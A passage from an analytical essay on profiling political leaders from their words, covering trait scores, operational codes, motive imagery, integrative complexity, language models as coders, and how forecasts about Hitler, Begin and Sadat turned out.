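where the standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread. If the group averages 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the prime minister is 0.4 standard deviations below average, or slightly more trusting than most. Halistoprak, Özdamar and Young published a dataset that places Donald Trump in this way, by his distance from other American presidents.

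### From traits to a style

Hermann combines the traits to judge how a leader treats constraints, whether the leader is open to information, and whether the leader cares more about solving problems or about relationships. The leadeR package turns her typology into explicit rules. It classifies a leader as respecting constraints if need for power and belief in control are both below the threshold, and as challenging them otherwise. It classifies a leader as open to information if conceptual complexity exceeds self-confidence, or if both are high. The task orientation score determines whether the leader is classified as focused on problems or on relationships.

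| Constraints | Information | Focus | Style | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Closed | Problems | Expansionistic | Tries to extend own power and influence |
| Challenges | Closed | Relationships | Evangelistic | Recruits others to a cause already decided on |
| Challenges | Open | Problems | Incremental | Keeps room for manoeuvre and works around obstacles |
| Challenges | Open | Relationships | Charismatic | Draws others in and persuades them to act |
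| Respects | Closed | Problems | Directive | Steers policy personally, within the rules |
| Respects | Closed | Relationships | Consultative | Checks that important people will not object |
| Respects | Open | Problems | Reactive | Does what the situation and key supporters allow |
| Respects | Open | Relationships | Accommodative | Builds consensus and shares responsibility |

Two other traits, distrust and in-group bias, describe how the leader approaches the outside world. Low distrust indicates a cooperative approach and high distrust a competitive one, but the leader's level of in-group bias qualifies either interpretation.

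The leadeR manual illustrates the rules with made-up scores for three speeches by one leader. Need for power averages 0.48, just under the threshold of 0.50, and belief in control 0.437, just under 0.44. The leader therefore respects constraints. Conceptual complexity is high at 0.58. Self-confidence, at 0.79, is below its threshold of 0.81 but still higher than conceptual complexity, so the leader counts as closed to information. Task orientation is 0.62, above the threshold of 0.59, so the style is directive. Distrust is low, so the approach to the world is cooperative.

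But belief in control missed its threshold by about three thousandths. A slightly higher score would have changed the style from directive, a leader who works within the rules, to expansionistic, one who tries to extend his power. An analyst who had only the second speech would have called the same person evangelistic and competitive. These numbers are illustrative, and one speech is usually too short to score, but real leaders' scores also fall near thresholds. The style labels are convenient for a briefing, but they don't show how close the scores were to a threshold, which the reader needs to know. The package can at least estimate the uncertainty by recomputing each score many times from random resamples of the text.

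### The operational code

Nathan Leites's study of Soviet thinking was largely interpretive. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George reduced Leites's approach to ten questions about a leader's beliefs. Five are philosophical, such as whether politics is basically harmonious or hostile and how much anyone can control history. The other five are instrumental, such as how best to pursue a goal and when to take risks. Ole Holsti then sorted the possible answers into types, assuming that a leader's beliefs would fit together. For example, someone who thinks conflict is permanent should also be pessimistic and cautious. Later researchers found that real leaders mixed beliefs from several types, and that these beliefs varied with the subject and over time.

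Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young therefore work from the bottom up. Their Verbs in Context System, which they explain in Post's volume, takes each verb in a text and records who is acting. "Self" means the speaker or the speaker's own side, and "other" means everyone else. The coder then gives the verb a weight:

- reward, +3
- promise, +2
- appeal or support, +1
- oppose or resist, −1
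- threaten, −2
- punish, −3

When President Carter said in January 1980 that Soviet forces "have invaded" Afghanistan, the verb described a hostile act by someone else, so it counts as "other, −3". The coder also notes the tense, the target and whether the matter is domestic or foreign, and discards verbs that are neutral or unrelated to politics. Most researchers use prepared speeches for this method because they think these give more insight into a leader's beliefs than the spontaneous remarks Hermann prefers.

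From these codes come the ten indices. P stands for philosophical and I for instrumental, and the fourth instrumental index has two parts.

| Index | Belief | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 | Others are friendly or hostile | (cooperative − hostile verbs) / all verbs, for others |
| P-2 | Optimism about reaching goals | Average weight of verbs for others / 3 |
| P-3 | The future is predictable | 1 − variation in verbs for others |
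| P-4 | Own control over events | Verbs for self / verbs for self and others |
| P-5 | Role of chance | 1 − (P-3 × P-4) |
| I-1 | Best strategy is cooperation or conflict | (cooperative − hostile verbs) / all verbs, for self |
| I-2 | Intensity of own tactics | Average weight of verbs for self / 3 |
| I-3 | Willingness to take risks | 1 − variation in verbs for self |
| I-4a | Flexibility between cooperation and conflict | 1 − I-1, ignoring the sign of I-1 |
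| I-4b | Flexibility between words and deeds | 1 − the gap between their shares of verbs for self |
| I-5 | Usefulness of each kind of action | Share of verbs for self in each of the six categories |

"Variation" here is 0 if all the verbs fall into one of the six categories and 1 if they are spread evenly across them. The reasoning for I-3 is that a leader who mixes tactics is hedging. Oddly, this means a leader who only appealed for calm would get the highest possible score for accepting risk.

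For example, an invented leader's speeches might contain 50 codable verbs. Twenty describe the leader's own side, 14 of them cooperative and 6 hostile. Thirty describe others, 12 of them cooperative and 18 hostile.

- I-1 = (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.40
- P-1 = (12 − 18) / 30 = −0.20
- P-4 = 20 / 50 = 0.40

On the verbal scales of Walker and his colleagues, this leader finds the political world "somewhat hostile" and believes in a "definitely cooperative" strategy. The leader also sees others as responsible for more of what happens than his or her own side.

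The method predicts behaviour from beliefs by placing the leader on a chart with cooperation on one axis and control on the other. Our leader is cooperative with less than half the control. Walker and his colleagues expect such a leader to cooperate in general but to depart from tit for tat by appeasing or bluffing. The leader may keep making concessions after the other side has escalated, or may open with a threat and back down when the other side threatens back. In a border dispute, we would expect the leader to offer talks, then offer them again after the neighbour moved troops forward.

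This forecast deserves little confidence. The method predicts that leaders who divide control about equally between themselves and others will answer in kind, and a control index of 0.40 is not far from half. In a speech of December 1961, Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had almost the same view of others (−0.21) and the same strategy (+0.41), but his control index was 0.53, so the method predicts that he would mostly reciprocate.

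The comparison group can change the forecast. Half is the natural midpoint of the control scale, but leaders may talk mostly about what other people do. Suppose the leaders in a norm group give their own side only a quarter of the verbs on average. Then 0.40 is high, which puts our leader on the other side of the chart, among cooperative leaders with a strong sense of control. Walker and his colleagues expect these leaders to exploit the other side's concession by escalating after it, or to compel one by escalating first. From the same words, an analyst using the midpoint would predict a second offer of talks, and an analyst using the norm group would predict a harder line. Researchers use both absolute scores and comparisons with a norm group.

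A leader's profile also depends on which norm group the scores are compared with. Kesgin and McCormick complain that researchers have rarely disclosed who is in their norm groups, and that the members are nearly all men. They built a group of 52 American women politicians from 563 speeches and found that its average score for control over events was higher than those of the existing groups. A woman senator might therefore look unusually sure of her own influence when compared with past presidents, even if her score is typical of women politicians.

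Unlike I-1, I-2 takes account of how strong each act is. If our leader's 14 cooperative verbs were all appeals and the 6 hostile ones all punishments, the weights would add up to 14 − 18 = −4. Averaged over 20 verbs and divided by 3, that gives an I-2 of about −0.07, which is slightly hostile even though most of the verbs are cooperative. If the 14 were rewards and the 6 were objections, I-2 would be +0.60. I-1 is +0.40 in both cases.

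### Motives and complexity

David Winter counts images, which are phrases that express a motive for achievement, affiliation (a concern for warm relations) or power. Wanting something "new and better" is an achievement image, calling for a compassionate government is an affiliation image, and the phrase "shook the world" is a power image. Winter calculates the number of images per 1,000 words, then rescales the scores so that the average president gets 50 and the standard deviation is 10.

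Winter scored the first inaugural address of every elected American president from Washington to Clinton. Kennedy's contained 5.90 achievement images, 9.59 affiliation images and 11.81 power images per 1,000 words. The address was about 1,350 words long, so those figures come from roughly 8, 13 and 16 images. Kennedy's power score is among the highest, but seven fewer power images would have made it about average.

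Winter bases his expectations of a leader on what leaders with similar scores have done. Presidents who used more power images were more likely to take the country into war (a correlation of 0.52), and historians rated them greater. Those who used more affiliation images signed more arms limitation treaties. They also had more scandals, which Winter attributes to how easily self-seeking subordinates influenced them. He calls the causal link between a president's imagery and war "complex and tenuous", which seems right.

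Motive scores can also contradict a politician's reputation. University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run* (2007) describes Winter's reading of Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, the presidential rivals of 1996. Affiliation was the dominant motive in Dole's recent speeches, as it had been in Eisenhower's, even though Dole had a reputation for crustiness. Since 1994, Clinton had been moving away from a pattern heavy in achievement, which Winter associates with frustrated presidents such as Carter, and towards one he associates with enjoying the job.

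Peter Suedfeld's measure, integrative complexity, is based on the structure of a leader's reasoning, not on what the leader wants. Coders score each passage, usually a paragraph, on a scale from 1 to 7. A passage that recognises only one point of view gets 1. One that recognises several gets 3, one that relates them to each other gets 5, and one that sets them within an overarching framework gets 7. Phrases such as "on the other hand" often appear in passages that score 3, but according to the coding manual they are neither necessary nor sufficient, so coders have to understand the argument and cannot just search for phrases.

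The score doesn't measure whether the leader is right. Suedfeld and his co-authors point out that Neville Chamberlain was relatively complex at Munich and that Hitler, who was not, outmanoeuvred him. They also find that the score depends on the problem the person faces. Before the American Civil War, people who opposed slavery but wanted to preserve the Union scored higher than abolitionists or supporters of slavery, presumably because they had two aims to reconcile.

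Complexity can also fall sharply under stress. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee averaged 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 and 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, but his score recovered as soon as he had decided to surrender. In several studies, the complexity of leaders' statements dropped before a war, and before a surprise attack it dropped only on the attacker's side. An analyst would therefore use the measure more to notice that something has recently changed than to describe a leader's personality.

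### Clinical profiles and personality inventories

In Jerrold Post's clinical method, which produces no score, the profiler reconstructs the leader's life, identifies the events that shaped it, and places them in the culture and politics in which the leader grew up. The profiler then identifies the leader's character structure and recurrent patterns of behavior, such as how the leader has reacted to being cornered, flattered or betrayed, and infers from these how the leader is likely to negotiate, handle a crisis and make strategic decisions. Post found his psychiatric training insufficient for this, because psychiatrists learn to diagnose illness and most political leaders are psychologically normal.

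A clinician can give great weight to one revealing episode that would hardly affect a count of verbs. For example, Begin habitually corrected his Soviet jailers on Soviet law, and Carter learned more from this about how Begin would bargain than he could have from a conceptual complexity score. But nobody can recompute a clinical profile, and two psychiatrists reading the same biography may well choose different episodes.

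Walter Weintraub, another psychiatrist, counted grammatical features in presidents' speech, using the same categories he had used to study psychiatric patients. Frequent qualifiers such as "I think" suggest indecision, and he associated the pronoun "me" with passivity. Richard Nixon's speech during Watergate resembled that of Weintraub's depressed patients, and returned to its usual style after the crisis.

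Aubrey Immelman, a psychologist in Minnesota, uses a method that falls between clinical judgment and counting. His inventory draws on Theodore Millon's personality theory and contains 170 criteria grouped into twelve scales, such as dominant, ambitious and conscientious. The coder reads biographies and press reports and marks each criterion they support. Adding up the marks gives a score on each scale, and the pattern of high scores gives a description such as "ambitious and dominant". The result is more systematic than a case study and easier to compare across politicians. But most of the evidence is what other people have written about the leader, so a widely repeated anecdote can raise a score even if it is false.

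### Software and shared data

Coding by hand is slow, which kept samples small for many years. Profiler Plus, a program from the company Social Science Automation, made larger samples practical. It applies written rules to each sentence to identify the subject, the verb and the words around them, then counts the results for leadership trait analysis or the operational code. Unlike human coders, the same version of the program always gives the same text the same score.

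The program made large collections possible. Schafer and Lambert (2022) introduced one in *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)*, hoping to help bring psychology back into the study of foreign policy, which had neglected it partly for lack of data. PsyCL contains scores from over 54 million words of prepared and spontaneous speech. Its *Leaders* file covers 130 people from 34 countries, and a separate file follows them through 561 leader-years, each with at least 4,000 words. Researchers can use the leader-year file to check whether a leader became more distrustful after a war or a coup attempt, and to see who is in the norm group.

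PsyCL supplies raw counts for each speech, which users can combine in more than one way. Suppose a leader gives a short speech with 10 verbs about self, all cooperative, and a long one with 90, half cooperative and half hostile. Their I-1 scores are +1.00 and 0. Averaging the two scores gives +0.50, while pooling the verbs gives (55 − 45) / 100 = +0.10. PsyCL recommends adding up the counts before calculating, because many speeches are too short to score on their own, but published studies have used both methods.

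Automation hasn't made the scores entirely stable either. The online version of Profiler Plus changed between the submission and publication of Kesgin and McCormick's article, and the new version gave slightly different scores for the same speeches. The journal's editors also could not reproduce some of the group averages, because the files were too large for the online program.

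## Whether the scores measure the person

Scoring software has more or less settled the argument about careless coders, but it hasn't made the scores a more valid measure of the leader. Researchers have tested validity by comparing leaders' scores with what their states did, what the leaders said in private, and how the same leaders scored when they spoke to other audiences or held other jobs. The methods are moderately good at sorting many leaders but rather poor at describing an individual leader.

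### Scores and what states did

Hermann's main test, published in 1980, covered 45 heads of government. She used their words to score them on nationalism, belief in their ability to control events, need for power, need for affiliation, conceptual complexity and distrust, then compared the scores with records of their countries' foreign policy. Nationalistic, distrustful leaders who wanted power, believed they could control events and scored low on complexity tended to govern countries that acted more independently. Leaders with the opposite profile tended to govern countries that involved themselves more with others.

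This is what Hermann's theory predicts, and 45 leaders is a large sample for this field. But the six traits did not include self-confidence or task orientation, which her method now scores and uses to help assign a leader's style label. The design also cannot separate the leader's effect from the country's. An Israeli prime minister of the 1960s had good reason to mention hostile outsiders, and Israel had good reason to act alone, whoever held the office.

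A correlation across leaders also says less about any one of them than it seems to. Winter's correlation of 0.52 between power images in inaugural addresses and entry into war is high by the standards of personality research. Squared, it gives 0.27, so differences in imagery account for about a quarter of the differences in war entry. If both quantities followed bell curves, the chance that a president with above-average power imagery was also above average in going to war would be

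1/2 + arcsin(0.52)/π ≈ 0.67

War entry doesn't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an adviser who relied on the imagery would be wrong about one president in three, compared with one in two for someone tossing a coin. With about 35 presidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, and at 0.2 the adviser would be wrong 44 percent of the time.

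Some of the correlation may also arise because approaching wars shaped the speeches. Seven states had already seceded when Abraham Lincoln gave his first inaugural address, and any president in his place would have talked about power. Profilers reply that they never expected personality alone to explain what leaders do, which is why they favour if/then predictions.

Winter, Hermann, Walker and Weintraub tried something closer to a forecast when they combined their methods to profile George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, then checked their predictions in a follow-up. The check was to their credit, but they graded their own predictions without a baseline, and they judged a war consistent with their profile of Bush as a peacemaker.

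Research on integrative complexity is better designed in one respect, because it compares leaders with themselves over time. A speechwriter's habits or a translator's choices matter less if they stay the same from one month to the next. In 1977 Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock compared crises that ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950) with crises that did not (Agadir in 1911, the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis). Messages from the crises that ended in war were less complex. The finding that complexity falls on the attacker's side comes from Suedfeld and Susan Bluck's later study of nine surprise attacks.

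Both studies began with famous cases whose outcome everyone knew. An analyst in the middle of a crisis doesn't know the outcome, and complexity also falls under other kinds of stress. Suppose, with invented figures, that one crisis in fifty leads to a surprise attack, and that complexity drops before 80 percent of attacks but also in 20 percent of other crises. Of 1,000 crises, 20 end in an attack, and 16 of those show the drop. The drop also appears in 196 of the other 980. The chance of an attack after a drop is therefore 16/212, or about 7.5 percent. That is nearly four times the base rate and a good reason to look more closely, but about 12 in 13 such warnings would be false.

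### Public words and private beliefs

Political scientists have mostly assumed that politicians adapt their language to the strategic situation. *Revealing their true colors?*, a study of politicians' emotional appeals, starts from the rival view in psychology that language is a characteristic of the speaker. Profilers need this rival view to be at least partly right. Yet Ole Holsti, who built the early typology of operational codes, wrote that political speech aims to "persuade, justify, threaten, cajole, manipulate" and otherwise influence its audience.

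A leader's scores may partly reflect the speechwriter. Ted Sorensen drafted much of Kennedy's inaugural address, and a few of his phrases could account for Kennedy's unusually high power score. Profilers reply that leaders choose their writers, correct the drafts and decide what to say aloud. This is a fair answer for policy positions but a weaker one for small differences in wording. A coder would count the choice between "we will resist" and "we will respond", which a busy president may never notice.

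Using interviews, as Hermann prefers, reduces speechwriters' influence but doesn't rule out deliberate deception. Brian Dille, who compared prepared and spontaneous remarks by Reagan and the elder Bush, raised the possibility of impression management, in which leaders present themselves as they want others to see them. In a speech meant to reassure, Hitler told the Reichstag on 17 May 1933 that Germany wanted peace and would respect other nations. A count of the speech's cooperative and hostile verbs would probably have produced a reassuring operational code.

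The profilers' best reply is that people find it harder to fake how they talk than what they say. Someone who lies about his intentions may still give himself away in his pronouns, his qualifiers or the structure of his arguments. The studies of surprise attacks support this a little, since attackers have good reason to hide their plans and the complexity of their statements fell anyway. But the reply is weaker for measures such as the operational code, which counts threats, promises and appeals, because a deceiver would choose those with care.

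Kennedy is one of the few leaders on whom researchers can test this, because he secretly recorded White House meetings. Marfleet (2000) compared his public and private statements during the Cuban missile crisis and found that they did not give the same operational code throughout. Jonathan Renshon's article *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009) reached a more favourable conclusion about Kennedy, as its title indicates.

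The two conclusions are compatible if public words are a fair guide to a leader's general outlook but a poorer one in a crisis, when every statement is also tactical. In October 1962 Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. He privately let Khrushchev know that American missiles would leave Turkey, and his administration kept that part of the settlement secret. An analyst who had correctly scored Kennedy's general beliefs from his speeches would still have had no sign of the concession that helped end the crisis. Both studies also concern one president, and nobody has tapes of most of the leaders intelligence agencies want to understand.

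Letters provide some further evidence. Kesgin (2019) reports in *Turkey's Erdoğan* that Suedfeld and Rank found revolutionary leaders about as complex in letters to particular people as in writings for the public. But Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld found that people show more complexity when they and their audience do not fully agree. If so, a president surrounded by admirers may score low on complexity partly because nobody presses him to explain himself.

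Many profilers fall back on the claim that the public personality is the one that counts. In *Personality or role?*, Cuhadar, Kaarbo and colleagues (2017) argue that it matters more than the private one for explaining how leaders decide and what policies they choose. The argument has some merit, because a prime minister who has spent ten years sounding defiant has supporters who expect defiance and will find it politically damaging to stop. But anyone hoping to persuade a leader in a private conversation needs to know what he privately fears and wants, which a profile of his public personality may not show.

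### The same leader before other audiences and in other jobs

Kesgin used Profiler Plus to compare interviews that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gave to Turkish and foreign media. The 119 interviews, 62 for Turkish media and 57 for foreign media, were all about foreign policy and dated from his time as prime minister between 2003 and 2013. Cuhadar and her colleagues did a similar analysis of Turgut Özal, Süleyman Demirel and Abdullah Gül, who had each been both prime minister and president of Turkey. Gül had also been foreign minister.

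The table gives Gül's and Erdoğan's scores beside the average for a norm group of 284 world leaders, with the group's standard deviation in brackets.

| Trait | World leaders | Gül, prime minister | Gül, foreign minister | Gül, president | Erdoğan at home | Erdoğan abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in control | 0.35 (0.05) | 0.338 | 0.361 | 0.268 | 0.410 | 0.355 |
| Need for power | 0.26 (0.05) | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.211 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
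| Conceptual complexity | 0.59 (0.06) | 0.540 | 0.591 | 0.580 | 0.623 | 0.574 |
| Self-confidence | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.446 | 0.534 | 0.484 | 0.331 | 0.383 |
| Task orientation | 0.63 (0.07) | 0.796 | 0.704 | 0.660 | 0.696 | 0.590 |
| Distrust | 0.13 (0.06) | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| In-group bias | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.073 | 0.101 |
| Interviews | | 11 | 20 | 40 | 62 | 57 |

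Erdoğan's score for need for power was identical at home and abroad, and his scores for distrust and self-confidence did not differ significantly. His task orientation score differed by 1.5 of the norm group's standard deviations (p = 0.001). His complexity score also differed (p = 0.016), and there was weaker evidence of a difference in belief in control and in-group bias.

These differences gave Erdoğan two profiles. He came across as a leader who challenges constraints and tries to extend his power when speaking to Turkish journalists, but as one who respects constraints and builds consensus when speaking to foreign ones. Kesgin also seems to have reversed two labels. By the rule in the article, a leader with high complexity and low self-confidence is open to information. Erdoğan fits that description at home, yet Kesgin classifies him as closed at home and open abroad. If a specialist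 can make this mistake without anyone noticing before publication, the reader of a short briefing has little chance of catching it.

The foreign profile is also hard to reconcile with the best-known thing Erdoğan did abroad in those years. At Davos in January 2009, he quarrelled with the Israeli president, Shimon Peres, and walked off the stage when the moderator refused him more time. Kesgin suggests that a focus on relationships may explain this too, because Erdoğan felt bound to the Palestinians. That may be right, but few people would have predicted the walkout from the profile.

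Hermann anticipated differences of this kind and treats them as information. She argues that a leader whose scores change with the audience is probably responding to the people he deals with, while one whose scores change with the topic is probably attending to the problem. She expected leaders of poorer countries to be more charming abroad, where they want something, and more directive at home. This is a reasonable use of the scores if the analyst has enough text to separate the effects of audience and topic. Foreign journalists ask about relations between countries, so even a leader with no interest in charming them would use more words about relationships when answering.

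A change of office raises the same problem. Cuhadar and her colleagues conclude that the traits of the three Turkish leaders they studied were fairly stable. They found only three statistically significant changes. Demirel and Gül were both less focused on tasks as president than as prime minister, and Gül's belief that he could control events fell between the foreign ministry and the presidency. Two of these changes were significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Özal's scores fell on all seven traits, but none of the declines was significant.

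Cuhadar and colleagues compared three leaders' scores on seven traits as prime minister and as president. Two of the 21 comparisons were significant at the 10 percent level, about as many as chance would produce. But both were on task orientation, which they had predicted would fall because the Turkish presidency was then largely ceremonial. That makes chance a less convincing explanation, and the office probably did change how these men talked.

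A non-significant change is also weak evidence that a leader is stable when one of his profiles comes from 11 interviews. Between the premiership and the presidency, Gül's belief in control fell by 1.4 of the norm group's standard deviations and his need for power by 1.3. Neither change was significant, but an analyst would treat differences of that size between two leaders as important. Gül's need for power changed about twice as much between the two jobs as it differed among the three men as prime ministers (0.249 for Özal, 0.282 for Demirel and 0.276 for Gül). The results for complexity are better, because the three men's scores as prime ministers spanned 0.124 and none moved by more than 0.04 when he became president.

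Labels changed more easily than scores. Demirel's complexity score fell only from 0.598 to 0.579, but this took it below the norm group's average of 0.59, so his label changed from open to information to closed to it. Gül's label changed from respecting constraints as prime minister to challenging them as foreign minister, then back to respecting them as president.

Other leaders show the same unevenness. Jonathan Renshon found that only three of the ten operational code indices changed significantly for George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dille and Young found that Jimmy Carter's complexity stayed high throughout his term while Bill Clinton's fell. Hermann replies that stability is itself a personality trait, which some leaders have more of than others. But that explanation fits any result unless the theory also predicts which leaders will change. Cuhadar and her colleagues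 tested such predictions, expecting more change from leaders who respect constraints, are open to information or think in complex terms. The results were mixed, and Özal, easily the most complex of the three, was the only one with no significant change.

Hermann's earlier study of the Soviet Politburo found that task orientation was the trait most sensitive to audience, topic and spontaneity, and that distrust and self-confidence were the least sensitive. Erdoğan's interviews fit this pattern well, and task orientation was also what changed when Demirel and Gül became president. It seems to depend heavily on the agenda, which is unfortunate because it decides between the two styles in every pair of Hermann's typology.

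Translation seems to be a minor problem, at least for trained coders. Hermann compared native speakers' coding of original texts with her own coding of translations and found an average agreement of 0.92 across the seven traits.

### The psychiatrists and Barry Goldwater

Human judges can do far worse than software. In July 1964, a week after the Republicans nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president, the magazine *FACT* wrote to 12,356 American psychiatrists and asked whether he was psychologically fit for the office. Stanley Renshon (1996) reviewed the results in *The Psychological Assessment of Presidential Candidates*. Of the 2,419 who replied, 1,189 called Goldwater unfit and 657 called him fit.

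The 64 percent majority for "unfit" among those who gave a verdict is weak evidence of a professional consensus. Fewer than 10 percent of the psychiatrists whom *FACT* approached called Goldwater unfit, and those who answered were presumably the ones who felt strongly. *FACT* had also encouraged a verdict of "unfit" in its covering letter, by asking them to explain Goldwater's "public temper tantrums" and to say whether his two nervous breakdowns affected his fitness, as though the breakdowns were an established fact.

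The respondents agreed on little in their comments. Paranoid personality was the most common diagnosis, but it appeared in only about 12 percent of the 163 published comments. Others diagnosed schizophrenia, a narcissistic disorder or a severe obsessive-compulsive neurosis, and one psychiatrist's main worry was suicide. Another found Goldwater "exceptionally well-adjusted". Three respondents cited his having a Jewish father and a Protestant mother as an explanation, one for mental instability, one for his ambition and temper, and one for his position on human rights.

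Many respondents also mixed diagnosis with politics. One went from Goldwater's brittle personality to his outdated view of the Constitution in consecutive sentences, and another thought Goldwater rejected federal power because it reminded him of a stronger father. Stanley Renshon points out that Goldwater's defenders did this too, and nearly a dozen of them treated his conservatism as evidence of good health. The liberal leanings of psychiatrists therefore don't fully explain the problem. Renshon attributes it to the emotional pull of a campaign and recommends making such assessments before one starts.

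The magazine's editor, Ralph Ginzburg, had also cut qualifying phrases and merged different people's comments. Goldwater sued for libel and won. The American Psychiatric Association condemned the survey at the time, and in 1973 it adopted the Goldwater rule, under which members should not offer a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined.

Defenders of clinical profiling can fairly say that the survey was nothing like their work. Post's teams questioned people who had met the leader, while *FACT*'s respondents filled in a questionnaire from what they had read in the press. The association's statement seemed to allow for an assessment based on a detailed life history and a proper examination. But profilers who have more time and biographical detail still have feelings about the subject, and an agency's psychiatrists seldom profile leaders towards whom their government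 is neutral. The survey's most useful lesson is that judges who share a political outlook can agree with one another for reasons that have nothing to do with the person they are judging.

### Language models as coders

Language models could combine the software's consistency with some of the clinician's understanding. Unlike a word list, a model can distinguish "we will never abandon our friends", which expresses warmth, from "we will never forget what our friends did", which may not.

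*Measuring Politicians' Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis* (Birkenmaier and Lechner, 2025), the German study of agency and communion, is the most careful attempt so far. The researchers had people hand-code a set of sentences from parliamentary speeches, social media posts and broadcast interviews, then tested three kinds of program against those codes: an older statistical method based on word counts, a smaller language model that they trained for the task, and a large language model given instructions and a few examples. DeepSeek-V3, given examples, had the highest F1 score, which rewards finding real cases and penalises false alarms. When the researchers applied the model more widely, politicians from left-leaning parties signalled communion more often, but the results for agency were inconclusive.

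Human coders labeled the sentences by the impression the words gave them, so a high F1 score means that the model's labels largely match theirs. It doesn't show that a politician who sounds warm is warm. Birkenmaier and Lechner therefore call what they measure "public" personality.

*Making Uncertainty Visible*, by other researchers at the same institute, tested how far the finding depended on the choice of program. It repeated the analysis in 960 versions, varying the model, the instructions, the sample of sentences and the statistics. It did not rerun DeepSeek-V3, because nobody can guarantee that a commercial model will give the same answers again. Most versions found an effect in the same direction as the original. But when the sample was 300 sentences from each of the seven parties, most estimates were compatible with no effect, perhaps in part because this sample was much smaller.

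Two of the language models, Gemma3 and LLaMA3, gave consistently much lower estimates than the other methods, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Another model, Teuken, failed to label more than half of the text in every version. These failures were spread unevenly across the parties, and a model that skips more of one party's sentences can create a false difference between parties. The old word-count method labelled every sentence, performed about as well as several of the newer methods, and could probably have supported the same conclusion with far less computation.

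So language models can code politicians' words roughly as people do, but there is little evidence that they do it better than simpler software. All of the evidence also concerns party averages, which can be accurate even when the scores for individual politicians are far off. Unlike a word counter, a language model that recognises the speaker may let his reputation affect the score. Researchers can remove names from a transcript, but the model may still recognise a famous leader by his well-known phrases.

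AI is also changing the texts themselves, because leaders and their staff can now use it to write. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) had three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini) rewrite texts by people whose characteristics the researchers knew. The texts included speeches by 710 members of Congress and essays by 2,348 people who had taken a personality test. The researchers trained programs on the original texts to predict an author's characteristics, then tested the programs on the rewritten texts.

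The programs' F1 scores fell by only about 6 percent on average, and for each characteristic, most programs showed no significant decline. Gender was the worst affected, with 31 percent of the programs doing significantly worse. The edits were fairly light and were made by models that are now old. A speech that an AI drafts from a few notes might contain much less information about the speaker.

Rewriting weakened the links between personality and particular words more than it weakened overall patterns. In the original essays, people who scored high on openness used more long words, but this link disappeared after rewriting. The link between neuroticism and negative emotion words survived. Rewriting also skewed the programs' guesses, so that they overestimated authors' ages and mistook Republicans for Democrats more often than the reverse.

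This matters more for leadership trait analysis than one might expect from the 6 percent figure, because Hermann's method relies on particular words. An AI editor that changes "absolutely" to "largely" throughout a speech raises the leader's score for conceptual complexity, even though the leader's thinking hasn't changed. A leader who knew how the scoring worked could ask for that edit. Profilers have always had to allow for speechwriters, but those writers had different habits. If many governments draft with the same few models, their leaders may start to resemble one another in prepared texts, which would make unscripted interviews even more valuable than Hermann thought.

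## How forecasts about named leaders have turned out

A profile based on unreliable scores could still be useful if its forecasts came true. Governments have declassified some forecasts and held inquiries into some of the bad ones, so outsiders can check a number of individual cases. Insight into the leader's character, or lack of it, explains surprisingly little of either the successes or the failures.

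### Hitler and the Camp David leaders

The most celebrated success is the study of Hitler that the OSS commissioned in 1943. Langer ended *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler* with eight ways Hitler's career might finish and how likely he thought each was.

| Possible end | Langer's view in 1943 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dies of natural causes | Remote | No |
| Flees to a neutral country | Extremely unlikely | No |
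| Dies in battle | A real possibility | No, though German radio claimed it |
| An assassin kills him | Possible | A bomb injured him in July 1944 |
| Goes insane | Not to be ruled out | No clear collapse |
| The army overthrows him | Rather remote | Officers tried in July 1944 and failed |
| The Allies capture him | Most unlikely of all | No |
| Kills himself | Most plausible | Yes, on 30 April 1945 |

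Unlike many profilers, Langer committed to one outcome as the most plausible. He predicted that Hitler would kill himself, and he was right. But part of his reasoning was that Hitler had often threatened suicide, so anyone who knew of the threats and took them seriously could have made the same forecast without a theory of Hitler's childhood.

The details of Langer's forecast depended more on his psychological analysis and were less accurate. He expected Hitler to stage the most dramatic death he could devise, perhaps by having a fanatical follower kill him, and feared that the resulting legend might last for generations. Hitler shot himself in private, and his staff burned the body. Langer also thought Hitler would probably withdraw to his mountain retreat near Berchtesgaden, but he stayed in Berlin. But Langer correctly expected him to appear in public less and less as the defeats accumulated.

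Murray (1943), in a separate report for the OSS, also named suicide as Hitler's most likely end. The title page of Langer's report lists Henry Murray as a collaborator, so Murray's forecast is not independent confirmation. The CIA now credits Langer with predicting that Hitler would kill himself just before the German surrender, although Langer's list gives no timing.

The profiles of Begin and Sadat are the other famous success, but it is hard to say what they predicted, because Post reports no forecast that could have been scored. In its first study of Begin, Post's unit asked whether a man who had spent his life in opposition could compromise and build a consensus. It left the question open, though the summit depended on the answer. Begin eventually agreed to return all of Sinai to Egypt and to let the Israeli parliament vote on removing the settlements there.

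The unit did better with Sadat. Its April 1977 study said he saw himself as a grand strategist, would concede on tactics if he thought he would reach his larger goals, and often launched bold initiatives over his advisers' objections. Seven months later Sadat flew to Jerusalem, and his foreign minister resigned in protest. Readers of the study had less reason than most people to be surprised. But Post does not suggest that anyone in his unit foresaw the trip, and Sadat had already shown his habit of taking bold initiatives when he expelled his Soviet military advisers in 1972 and attacked Israel in 1973.

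At a dinner for Middle East specialists in the spring of 1978, a senior official argued that Begin and Sadat were so different that nobody should ever put them in the same room. Carter succeeded after bringing them to Camp David, but he mostly kept them apart there, so the outcome could be evidence for or against the official's view.

### Leaders who took the gamble

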